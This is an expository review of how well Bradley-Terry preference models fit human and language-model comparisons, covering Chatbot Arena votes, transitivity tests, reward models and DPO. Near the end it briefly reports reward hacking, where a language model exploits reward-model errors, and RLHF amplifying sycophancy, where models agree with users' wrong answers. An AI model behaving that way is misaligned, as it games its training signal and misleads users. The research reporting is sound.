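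Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry holds if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two separate distributions. The odds that one response beats another then depend on each response's worth, which is how often it appears as a chosen response relative to how often it appears as a rejected one. The logarithm of the worth is the score. Independence fails if someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one, as if A+ were a corrected draft of A. This is a reason to suspect misfit but doesn't prove it, because dependent draws can still produce preferences that follow Bradley-Terry. They add that testing for independence may be difficult when the responses are long texts.

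### Small differences and hidden differences

Xing's model of attention separates how much better an item is from how easily people notice it. For each pair,

log-odds = η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in value that a person would see after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β measures how much of that difference reaches the choice, and the default η covers influences such as the order of the responses or an eye-catching format. The idea comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people acquire information only as far as it is worth the effort. When information is expensive, β is low. Xing uses the theory as motivation for the formula and does not derive the formula from it in general.

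In Xing's three-item example, the defaults are zero. A is worth 1 more than B, with a multiplier of e, and B is worth 1 more than C, with a multiplier of 5e. A is worth 2 more than C, but the multiplier for that pair is only e/2, so people choose A over C no more consistently than A over B.

If the multiplier were the same for every pair, it would only rescale the scores. Some defaults also leave the fit intact. For example, annotators' general liking for concise answers can give each answer a fixed bonus for brevity, and the log-odds still sum to zero around every loop. Bradley-Terry then fits perfectly and a check for cyclic components would find none, but the scores combine value with the bonus and can rank a short, poor answer above a long, good one.

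Labels alone do not determine the separate parts of Xing's formula. If 52% of people choose A over B, the log-odds are 0.08, which could come from a value difference of 0.08 with a multiplier of 1 or a difference of 8 with a multiplier of 0.01. Xing proves that if defaults can vary freely between pairs, any values can fit any set of choice rates. If defaults are zero, any values that agree with the majorities can fit the rates. In that case, the majorities still give the correct order as long as no multiplier is zero, even when the fitted scores get it wrong. They do not show how large the differences are.

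More labels help only if attention is high enough. To distinguish a difference of Δ from one of −Δ with at most a 5% chance of error either way, an analyst needs at least 324 labels if βΔ is 0.1. The minimum rises to 32,400 if attention is ten times lower, and no number of labels is enough if attention is zero.

Trade-offs produce the same ambiguity for another reason. The formula for normally distributed weights divides the average lead in value by its standard deviation, so one over that standard deviation acts like an attention multiplier. This factor is about eleven times larger for A+ against A than for A against B. But annotators comparing A with B see large differences and weigh them differently, so more time need not bring them closer to agreement. More time could help a great deal if they had instead missed a factual error, but the choice rates could be identical in both cases.

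Response times may provide some of the missing information. Xing analyzed an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true differences were known. A choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time gave 0.035 bits about the size, and the average time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. People also varied sixfold in how strongly their choices responded to the same difference. However, this was a perceptual task with a correct answer, and the experiment does not show that response times would distinguish disagreement about weights from failure to notice something.

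### Sensitivity near certainty

When choices are nearly unanimous, small errors in the rates can have large effects on predictions for other pairs. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example with three options. Suppose B beats C 98% of the time and nobody has compared A with B. Bradley-Terry predicts that comparison by multiplying the odds of A over C by the odds of C over B, which here gives

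odds of A over B = (odds of A over C) × (0.02/0.98)

If A beats C 99.99% of the time, the predicted rate for A over B is 99.5%. (The paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%.) If A beats C 98.01% of the time, the prediction is 50.1%. A difference of less than two points in A's rate against C therefore changes the predicted rate for A over B by about 49 points.

The cause is that log-odds change steeply near probabilities of 0 and 1. Going from 98.01% to 99.99% raises the log-odds from 3.9 to 9.2, whereas going from 50% to 52% raises them by only 0.08. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit in any smooth single-score model of the usual kind. For Bradley-Terry, the large effects arise when two strong preferences have opposite effects on the prediction and nearly cancel. In the example, A and B are both far ahead of C, and the prediction depends on the small difference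 between those two large leads. If A almost always beats C and C almost always beats B, the prediction that A beats B stays near certainty whatever the exact rates.

Ordinary sampling error can greatly change the model's prediction. If A's true win rate against C is 99%, a sample of 100 comparisons will often show 98 or 100 wins. The model predicts an even split between A and B if the sample shows 98 wins, but predicts that A always beats B if it shows 100.

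Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the same effect in a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained it on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds, using direct preference optimization, which adjusts a language model from comparisons without a separate reward model. In each dataset, one animal beat a second in 99% of comparisons, the second beat a third at a rate that varied between datasets, and the first and third were never compared. Small changes in the varying rate sometimes moved the trained model's preferences from near 0 to near 100%. Not all of these jumps occurred where the theory predicted. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases or difficulties in training could explain this.

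They see a trade-off between representing strong preferences accurately and keeping other predictions stable. Asking people to rank three or more options at a time narrows the range of rates at which the extreme sensitivity occurs, but these rankings cost more to collect.

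## How large the misfit is in comparisons of language model outputs

On Chatbot Arena, two anonymous language models answer a visitor's prompt, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Each vote compares two answers, but the leaderboard scores whole models, so the items being compared are models and the choice rates are averages over many people's prompts. There is much less evidence about the size of the misfit for reward models, which score single responses.

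### Testing Bradley-Terry on Arena votes

Xing began with 57,477 votes on 64 models, dropped the 31% that were ties, and then dropped every pair of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group that remained had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Since 32 models have 31 free scores, Bradley-Terry places 43 restrictions on the 74 choice rates.

Sampling error would produce some cyclic component even if Bradley-Terry were exactly right. To measure this, Xing fitted the model and used it to generate 2,000 artificial datasets with the same number of votes per pair. The cyclic component made up 2.5% of the squared log-odds on average in these datasets and exceeded 3.5% in one in twenty. In the real votes it made up 4.2% (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test gave nearly the same p-value. Xing concludes that no single score could have generated these votes, but both tests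 assume the logistic curve, so a single-score model with another link function might still fit.

The misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, close to the 0.0038 that the one-eighth rule gives. Part of that loss is sampling error in the observed rates, and Xing's rough correction for it leaves about 0.0013 bits. Near an even split, that remaining loss means predictions are off by about 2 percentage points, compared with 15 in the original two-attribute example. With about 200 votes per pair, the standard error of a single rate is around 3.5 points, so the misfit is detectable only when all the pairs are tested together. The most inconsistent loop of three models was about three standard errors from zero, which is unsurprising given how many loops Xing examined.

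The result holds when the minimum is 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008), but it depends somewhat on how one treats ties. Counting each tie as half a win for both models pulls every rate towards 50% and raises the p-value for the same pairs to 0.06. If the analysis also includes sparsely compared pairs, the excess is no longer significant.

The votes are also much older than the July 2026 analysis, and the models include Claude 2.1 and 2023 versions of GPT-4. The rates pool different prompts and voters, which can produce this kind of inconsistency by itself, as in the earlier example of two groups.

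### Adding ties and correlations to the ranking model

In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used 1,374,996 comparisons of 129 language models, and 20.4% of the comparisons were ties. They extended the Arena ranking model by letting how readily people declare a tie vary between pairs of language models, whereas standard models of ties use one parameter for all pairs. They also let the language models' performances be correlated, as in Thurstone's full law.

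The table shows the typical error in the predicted number of votes for each outcome, giving more weight to pairs compared more often. The models in the first two rows count ties as half wins and predict only wins and losses, so their errors are not comparable with those of the other models, which also predict ties.

| Model | Error on the data used for fitting | Error on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
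| Bradley-Terry | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Bradley-Terry with correlations | 17.4 | 27.1 |
| One tie parameter | 77.3 | 52.8 |
| One tie parameter, with correlations | 75.6 | 52.6 |
| Ten tie parameters per model | 30.9 | 32.7 |
| Ten tie parameters per model, with correlations | 21.1 | 32.0 |
| Twenty tie parameters per model | 28.8 | 53.0 |

Adding correlations to the Bradley-Terry model reduces its error by 41% on the data used for fitting but by only 1% on held-out data. When Ameli and colleagues dropped ties instead of splitting them, adding correlations raised the held-out error slightly, from 30.0 to 30.4. The correlated model has 645 parameters instead of 129, and much of what it fits evidently does not carry over to new data. Even on the fitting data, with ties dropped, correlations improve the average log loss by only about 0.0013 bits per vote, roughly the size of Xing's corrected misfit.

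Better modeling of ties helps much more. Using ten tie parameters per model reduces the held-out error by 38%, although using twenty causes overfitting and eliminates the whole gain. This improvement is not evidence against a single score, because in one of the two tie models that Ameli and colleagues extended, the odds of a win against a loss follow Bradley-Terry exactly, no matter how often a pair ties.

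The rankings hardly change across 30 versions of the model. The lowest Kendall rank correlation between any two versions was 0.96, which means that those two versions order roughly 2% of pairs differently. The top-ranked language models keep their places, and most of the changes are lower in the rankings.

### Which pairs fit worst

A model with hundreds of free parameters has to learn from the votes alone which pairs are unusual. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, instead used information that was available before anyone voted. They sorted pairs into versions of the same model, different sizes from one generation, other models from the same lab, and unrelated models. They then fitted

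log-odds = k × (score difference)

with k fixed at 1 for unrelated models and free to vary for each kind of relative. If near-copies differ in only a few respects, votes between them should be more decisive than their scores imply, and k should exceed 1.

The main dataset has 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024. A second has 135,634 votes on 53 newer models from 2025. The multipliers were as follows.

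| Kind of pair | 2023–24 votes, without ties | 2023–24 votes, ties as half wins | 2025 votes, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

With ties excluded, the 95% intervals in the larger dataset all lie above 1, though the interval for versions is wide (1.20 to 1.76) because it is based on only 17 pairs. The 2025 data are too few to determine each multiplier separately, but together they reject Bradley-Terry (p = 0.004, or 0.008 after allowing for extra variation in the votes). A multiplier of k = 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

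A check without fitted scores gives similar results. For every pair of models with at least three shared opponents, Bakshi and colleagues compared the pair's direct results with those implied by their results against the shared opponents. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while the implied rate was 60.3%. The direct log-odds matched the implied ones almost exactly for unrelated models, with a slope of 0.99, but the slope was 1.28 for versions of the same model.

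This is the same pattern as in the example of the bicycle with the bell. Under Thurstone's full law, a multiplier of 1.37 means that the difference between two versions of a model has about half the variance of the difference between two unrelated models. The pattern is harder to reconcile with limited attention, which Xing proposed as a cause of the misfit. If voters struggled to notice differences between near-copies, their votes should be less decisive. Voters do declare more ties between versions of one model (44%, compared with 35% for unrelated models), but when they pick a winner, they agree with each other more than the scores predict.

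Votes tend to be more decisive when the two models' outputs are worded similarly. In the 2025 data, the multiplier was 12% higher for each standard deviation of similarity in wording. Once wording was included, the family labels added almost no information in the 2025 data, though they still helped in the 2024 data. These results don't establish that wording is the cause, since related models also share training data and tend to do well or badly on the same prompts. The effect remained after adjusting for 20 prompt topics, but topics that broad cannot capture every difference between prompts.

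Correcting for family relationships barely changes the leaderboard. On the main dataset, models move by 2.2 Elo points on average and by at most 8, and no two siblings swap places. On held-out votes, Bradley-Terry's log-odds between relatives are about 9% too close to zero, and the correction roughly halves this error. But most of the improvement in predicting votes comes from ties, and when Bakshi and colleagues applied the older correction unchanged to the 2025 models, they could not establish any gain in predicting winners.

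### Human judgments of single responses

A comparable test for reward models would need at least three responses to the same prompt and many human judgments of each pair. Such data are scarce, and few studies have used them to test transitivity.

MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, comes close. The human votes used in *OSCAR* (2026) cover answers by the same six models to each of 80 prompts. That makes 1,200 pairs of answers but only 1,689 votes, or about 1.4 per pair. One could pool the votes across prompts to test the six models, but there are far too few to test the six answers to any one prompt.

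A much larger dataset would not necessarily help. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. Nearly all are inferred from comment scores on forums such as Reddit, with a later comment counted as preferred to an earlier one if it scored higher. Preferences inferred this way cannot form a cycle, even if the readers' own preferences did. Jahan and colleagues examined transitivity only in the judgments of language models.

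Datasets with deliberate cycles also don't show whether people's overall preferences contain cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds such datasets from UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt and separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The paper selects three responses and changes the quality being compared from pair to pair, so that each response beats the next and the last beats the first. This tests whether a model can learn a cycle.

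Bakshi and colleagues report three smaller pieces of evidence from people. In a dataset of human preferences between summaries, pairs written by the same model had a multiplier of 1.17 (95% interval 1.08 to 1.24), but the training portion alone did not show the effect. In MultiPref, which paired models at random, the multipliers were 1.47 for different model sizes and 1.11 for other models from one lab, but there were too few comparisons to confirm either.

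In the PRISM project, 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. After adjustment for each model's overall quality, the ratings of two versions of the same model had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. This fits Thurstone's account of correlated impressions, but it does not show how badly a model with a separate score for each response would fit, because the correlation could come from prompts that suit both versions.

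Finding no cycles would not show that preferences are transitive either. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that most tests assume transitivity unless there is strong evidence against it, so a small dataset will usually pass. Toyoda's test instead assumes that weak transitivity fails unless there is strong evidence for it, which takes many comparisons to obtain. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 55% of the time, 420 comparisons of every pair would still give less than a 50% chance of a significant result. Toyoda leaves a matching test for strong transitivity to future work.

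### Choices made by language models themselves

Researchers can ask a language model the same question as often as they like, so they can measure its choice rates far more precisely. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, measured the choice rates of seven open-weight models on four sets of 50 items. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers gave every model every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

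For each set of three items, Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choice rates fell short of strong transitivity, counting the shortfall as zero if they satisfied it. They compared the average shortfall with simulations from a null model, in which the chance of choosing one item over another depends only on the gap between their average win rates. The null model lets that chance follow any nondecreasing curve as the gap grows, so the test doesn't assume a logistic shape. The null model is still an approximation, because average win rates bunch together at the extremes, so equal gaps in win rate need not mean equal gaps in score.

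Nearly every combination of language model and task violated strong transitivity by more than the null model predicted. The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues analyzed each combination of instruction wording and order separately, so mixing wordings or orders did not explain them. The table gives the average shortfall beyond the null model in those separate analyses, taking the median for each language model. It also gives the effective number of orderings in a mixture the researchers fitted to the choices. The shortfalls for half-lives cover six language models.

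| Task | Excess shortfall, lowest to highest model | Effective number of orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 2.6 to 9.2 points | 1.0 to 4.9 |
| Isotope half-lives | 1.9 to 7.7 points | 1.0 to 4.5 |
| Jokes | 1.1 to 5.8 points | 1.0 to 3.5 |
| City populations | 0.02 to 6.3 points | 1.0 to 4.9 |

Under the mixture, a language model draws one of up to five orderings for each choice and then follows Bradley-Terry, except that it sometimes picks at random. To check for overfitting, Chawla and colleagues repeatedly hid a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted the hidden pairs as well as or better than a single ordering, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives and little or no gain on jokes and cities.

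A mixture of several orderings cannot explain all of the misfit. The fitted mixture had only one ordering for Gemma 4 31B on moral dilemmas and for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, yet the excess shortfall was 3.3 and 7.7 points respectively. A single ordering with random choices satisfies strong transitivity, so something else must produce the violations in these cases. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a mixture of orderings from correlated noise.

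These results are not evidence about human preferences. In the factual tasks, the extra orderings reflect mistakes. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings but 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human votes on the moral dilemmas and found three orderings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. But those votes come from many people, so the separate orderings may only reflect disagreement between them. The published transitivity tests cover only the language models.

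To study the effect of pooling prompts, Bakshi and colleagues had four language models choose among two or three answers to each of 200 Arena prompts. In the usual extension of Bradley-Terry to three options, the third option does not affect the odds between the other two. But when a near-copy of one of the other answers replaced an unrelated third answer, it took votes mainly from the answer it resembled. Pooled over prompts, the log-odds between the other two answers shifted by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). Within prompts, the average shift was only 0.03 and its interval included zero, although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. Some of the misfit in comparisons of whole models may therefore come from averaging over prompts, and that part would not affect a reward model that compares responses to one prompt.

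### Small on average, but uneven

Average loss does not show how errors are distributed across comparisons. Xing's corrected figure of 0.0013 bits could come from errors of 2 points in every comparison, or from errors of almost 7 points in a tenth of them and none in the rest. The family results suggest that the errors are uneven. About 89% of Arena votes are between unrelated models, so those votes largely determine the scores, and predictions for votes between related models are less accurate.

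Nobody in these studies rated the answers on separate attributes, so whether two models belong to the same family is only a rough guide to whether comparing them involves trade-offs. Two versions of one model probably differ in fewer respects than two unrelated models, but the newer version need not be better in all of them. This may be one reason the multipliers are modest. In the two-attribute example, the corresponding ratio between A+ against A and A against B was about eleven.

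The Arena multipliers are also relative, so they could mean either that votes between near-copies are unusually decisive or that trade-offs make votes between unrelated models unusually indecisive. Whichever kind of pair is rarer will tend to have the larger prediction errors. In a dataset made up mostly of near-copies, the scores would mainly fit those comparisons and overstate how predictable choices between dissimilar items are.

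Bradley-Terry can still make useful predictions when statistical tests clearly reject it. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) reports that many datasets of game results deviate significantly from the model, yet Elo ratings predict well if the best Bradley-Terry fit is reasonable and there are enough games. On Arena, the scores are adequate for ranking models but less reliable for estimating how often a new version beats the old one. Simulations by Bakshi and colleagues suggest that about 260 votes directly comparing the two versions would be enough to estimate that rate to within 3 points, while votes comparing them with other opponents would leave an error of 2.5 points however many people voted.

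## What the misfit does to reward models and the systems trained on them

Chatbot Arena's 1.7 million votes cover about 130 language models, so the average model took part in more than 26,000 comparisons. Reward models are trained on far fewer comparisons per response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that annotators typically compare each response only once, which gives N/2 comparisons for N responses. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) also describe a single comparison per pair as typical in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*.

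With one pair of responses per prompt, the comparisons within a prompt can't form a loop, so a model that gave each response its own independent score could fit any set of labels. But a single label would push the gap between the two scores towards infinity, and the scores would carry no information about new responses. Reward models avoid this because one network computes every score from the text, so whatever it learns about accuracy from one prompt also changes scores on other prompts. This sharing again restricts which sets of labels the scores can fit.

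### Loops that run across prompts

Suppose a network scores responses only by their accuracy and clarity. In the training data, one prompt has a pair of responses with the marks of A+ and A from the worked example, another has a pair with the marks of A+ and B, and a third has a pair with the marks of A and B. The network gives equal scores to responses with equal marks, so the three pairs form a loop even though no response appears twice. The predicted log-odds around the loop must sum to zero, but the annotators' log-odds sum to 4.04. The network could avoid this mismatch only by scoring the same marks differently on different prompts, and then less of what it learned would carry over to new prompts.

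*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), a longer version of the work by Sun and colleagues, states what Bradley-Terry assumes about annotators. Each response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's two biases follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. Trade-off pairs violate the last assumption because annotators disagree about them far more than about dominance pairs. Sun and colleagues also prove that a network's scores approach the true ones as the amount of data grows, but the proof depends on those assumptions.

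### How the mix of pairs sets the scores

Suppose a reward model is fitted to the choices of the annotators in the worked example, and it scores each response by a weighted sum of its marks for accuracy and clarity. In dominance pairs, one response is half a point better on one attribute and equal on the other. In trade-off pairs, one response leads by 6.5 points on one attribute and trails by 6 on the other. Accuracy and clarity take each role equally often, so the best fit gives them equal weights.

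In every pair, one response's total score is half a point higher, so the model must predict the same win rate for all pairs. Annotators choose the higher-scoring response 98.7% of the time in dominance pairs and 57.9% of the time in trade-off pairs. The best single score gap is the log-odds of the average win rate, which depends on how common each kind of pair is.

| Share of dominance pairs | Average win rate | Score gap for half a point |
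|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.6% | 2.87 |
| 50% | 78.3% | 1.28 |
| 10% | 62.0% | 0.49 |

Half a point is worth almost six times as much in the first row as in the last, although the annotators are the same.

The mix of dominance and trade-off pairs can also distort the relative weights of the attributes. Suppose the dominance pairs differ only in accuracy, by half a point. In every trade-off pair, one response is 2 points more accurate and 1 point less clear. Its average lead is 0.5, and annotators choose it 94.3% of the time. A weighted sum can exactly match the choice rates for both kinds of pairs, with weights of 8.7 per point of accuracy and 14.6 per point of clarity. In the fitted model, a point of clarity therefore counts as much as 1.68 points of accuracy, although annotators on average value them equally.

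With equal weights, the model would predict that the more accurate response wins 99.98% of the trade-off pairs. The actual rate is lower because annotators differ in how they weight the attributes, but a weighted sum can match it only by giving clarity more weight. The model can then rank new responses in the wrong order. If one response is 1.5 points more accurate and 1 point less clear than another, 82% of annotators prefer it, but the model predicts 18%.

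Adding equally many pairs that differ only in clarity, again by half a point, helps little. The exchange rate falls to 1.58 and the prediction rises to 36%. If the trade-offs in that larger dataset had favored clarity instead, the model would have overvalued accuracy by the same factor. A neural network is more flexible than a weighted sum and could reduce some of these errors, but it still couldn't fit the loops if it gave each response a single score.

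### From score gaps to the trained model

Developers usually train a language model to maximize its average score minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues still present this as the standard procedure. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model's probabilities and the starting model's. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, recall that the ideal solution has a simple form:

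new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(score / β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between their scores. In the worked example, annotators split evenly between A and B, but the model fitted to all three pairs scores B 0.63 higher than A. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of B over A by 1.9. If the data contain no comparison of A with B, the difference is 4.04 and the multiplier is 57.

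The table gives the ideal result for a model that starts with equal probabilities for the three responses, with β = 1.

| Pairs in the data | A+ | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs, equally often | 63.9% | 23.5% | 12.6% |
| Without A against B | 57.5% | 41.8% | 0.7% |
| Without A+ against B | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Without A+ against A | 40.7% | 29.6% | 29.6% |

A+ comes first every time, but its probability ranges from 41% to 97.5%.

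A smaller penalty weight magnifies these differences, since halving β has the same effect as doubling every score. One experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) used a weight of 0.02. At that weight, even the gap of 0.63 would multiply B's likelihood relative to A by tens of trillions in the ideal solution. Training runs stop long before reaching that solution, so the formula gives the direction of the pressure and an upper limit on its effect.

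### Direct preference optimization

Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO) instead. Rafailov and colleagues obtained it by turning the formula around. A response's score equals β times the logarithm of its new probability over its starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. Substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

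loss = −ln logistic(β ln R_chosen − β ln R_rejected)

where R is the new probability divided by the starting one. Each response still has one number, β ln R, and the predicted log-odds are still differences between these numbers. Rafailov and colleagues themselves call the procedure equivalent to fitting a reparametrized Bradley-Terry model. If the language model can represent any set of probabilities, DPO leads to exactly the results in the table above.

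In real language models, changing the probability of one response also changes others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that this can do harm even when annotators follow Bradley-Terry exactly. In their example, three responses have true scores of 1, 2 and 0 and start out equally likely. The model has a single adjustable parameter, which can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If most of the data compare the first response with the third, DPO makes the first more likely and so makes the second, the best of the three, less likely. With β = 1 and nearly all the data on that one pair, the average true score falls from 1 to 0.85. Gopalan and colleagues note that training against a reward model could not lower the average score in this way.

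How often each pair appears therefore matters in DPO both because preferences may not fit a single score and because the language model may be unable to express the scores. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming Bradley-Terry, namely that what DPO learns depends on the distributions of chosen and rejected responses in the data. The result can differ greatly from that of training with a reward model.

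### When only the order matters

Sun and colleagues argue that much of this is harmless, because a reward model has to rank responses correctly but need not predict how often people would choose each one. In best-of-N sampling, a common use of reward models, the language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Changing the scores doesn't affect which response is kept, as long as their order stays the same. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* confirms this with a formula in which a response's chance of being kept depends only on its rank among the starting model's responses. *InfAlign* (2024) applies the idea to training by replacing each score with a calibrated one that depends only on rank.

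The sixfold difference in the value of half a point would not matter for these uses, but a wrong exchange rate and the ranking reversals described earlier would, because they change the order.

The theory behind the argument does not cover the difficult cases. Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator's chance of picking the better response depends only on how much better it is. The worked example violates this assumption, since A+ has the same average lead over A and B but very different win rates against them. Their guarantee also requires the reward model to mispredict fewer than 15% of the labels. When annotators split evenly on a pair, any model mispredicts half of their labels, so a dataset with even splits on 30% of its pairs fails this condition.

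Sun and colleagues also propose an alternative to Bradley-Terry. They train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without using its opponent as input, and use the classifier's log-odds as the score. With enough data, and if each response's score can be fitted independently, this method ranks responses by their average win rate. Bradley-Terry does the same when all pairs are equally common, so both methods then make the same reversals.

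One study compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Each trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses, and a separate "golden" reward model graded the picks. The classifiers generally did better, although Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The golden reward model also supplied the training labels, and the probability of a wrong label fell along a logistic curve as the gap between two responses' scores grew. The simulated annotators therefore followed Bradley-Terry exactly. The experiments are informative about noise and scarce data, but they cannot show what happens when human preferences don't fit a single score.

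Getting the scores in the right order is also not enough for standard training with a penalty, as the range of probabilities for A+ shows. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one response beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. People might hardly notice the difference between the two responses, but with a penalty weight of 1, training raises the probability of the second relative to the first about tenfold. Dominance pairs produce similarly near-certain choices, even when the improvement is tiny.

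Wang and colleagues replace each score with ln logistic(score − reference score), which flattens out above the reference. The factor of ten then shrinks to 1.01. In their experiments, this transformation improved responses and reduced reward hacking, in which a language model exploits errors in the reward model. Because the transformation keeps responses to a prompt in the same order, it can shrink exaggerated gaps between scores but cannot correct a wrong exchange rate between attributes.

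The gaps between responses' scores can also be too small. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with a perfect ranking can still train a language model arbitrarily slowly if it gives the language model's likely responses nearly equal scores. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. In some of their experiments, a less accurate reward model produced better results than the true reward. Developers often rescale rewards, which removes differences in overall size, but prompts whose responses mainly trade one attribute for another could still have smaller gaps than other prompts, and the language model could improve more slowly on them.

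### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum identify a problem that remains even if every ranking is correct. Suppose one language model answers a medical question better and another writes a better poem. Two developers agree on both judgments, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. Their labels are identical, so any training method that uses only those labels must choose the same model for both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them. This problem does not depend on Bradley-Terry or on inconsistent labels.

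Bradley-Terry uses the choice rate as a measure of importance. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone would prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The two choice rates are about the same, even though the medical error matters much more.

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five annotators gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs. Choosing a response and giving an amount reportedly took 6 to 10% longer than choosing alone. Whitfill and Slocum then changed DPO to minimize the squared error between the score gaps and the stated amounts.

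This could also remove the misfit in the worked example. If annotators accurately stated the leads in value on a common scale, the average leads would be 0.25 for A+ over A, 0.25 for A+ over B and zero for A over B. A single score can match all three, because average leads add up even when choice rates don't. The method would not help with judges who transform the difference on each attribute before adding, because their stated leads could form a cycle.

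In the first experiment, annotators judged two language models that differed on only three prompts, and also said which model they preferred overall. Training with stated amounts favored the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training with stated amounts favored the preferred model 91.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for ordinary DPO.

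A second experiment used simulated labels and gave a 50% higher average reward, but the same reward model supplied the exact score differences for training and graded the results. The experiment shows how useful perfect information about preference strength would be, but human estimates are much noisier.

The third experiment used the real amounts to train a full chatbot.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with stated amounts |
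|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred response, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred response, substantive differences | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred response, differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The new method did better on pairs that annotators considered important and worse on style, but it did not get more pairs right overall. This is what one would expect if training can improve on some prompts only by doing worse on others. However, the amounts were hypothetical, and another language model decided which differences were substantive. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) takes a related approach by adding ratings to the comparisons. Its error bound is, up to a constant factor, at least as good as the bound for using only the better of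 the two sources.

### Does the misfit explain excessive length?

Reward models often favor long answers, and language models trained on them become wordy. Misfit could contribute by distorting how much weight the reward model gives length relative to other attributes. But a general preference for long answers would also produce wordy models, and a single-score model could fit that preference perfectly, just as it could fit the preference for concise answers discussed earlier.

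*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* attributes a similar problem mainly to the annotators. The paper tested reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average than responses that corrected the mistake. Selecting the highest-scoring of N responses increased agreement with the user on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

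The paper also proves that misfit cannot reverse such a preference if the preference is strong enough. Suppose all choice rates between agreeing and correcting responses, actual and predicted, lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average. If the annotators' average log-odds in favor of agreement exceed 0.22 (a 56% majority), the fitted scores must favor agreement too. With average errors of 15 points, as in the worked example, the threshold rises to 1.67 (an 84% majority). The same reasoning applies to long and short answers. If reward models misfit as little as the Arena rankings do, misfit alone could reverse only weak preferences, though it could still exaggerate stronger ones.

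The misfit does not always favor longer text. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, one third of annotators strongly prefer long summaries, another third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But the medium summary beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, so a single-score model fitted to these comparisons ranks it first.

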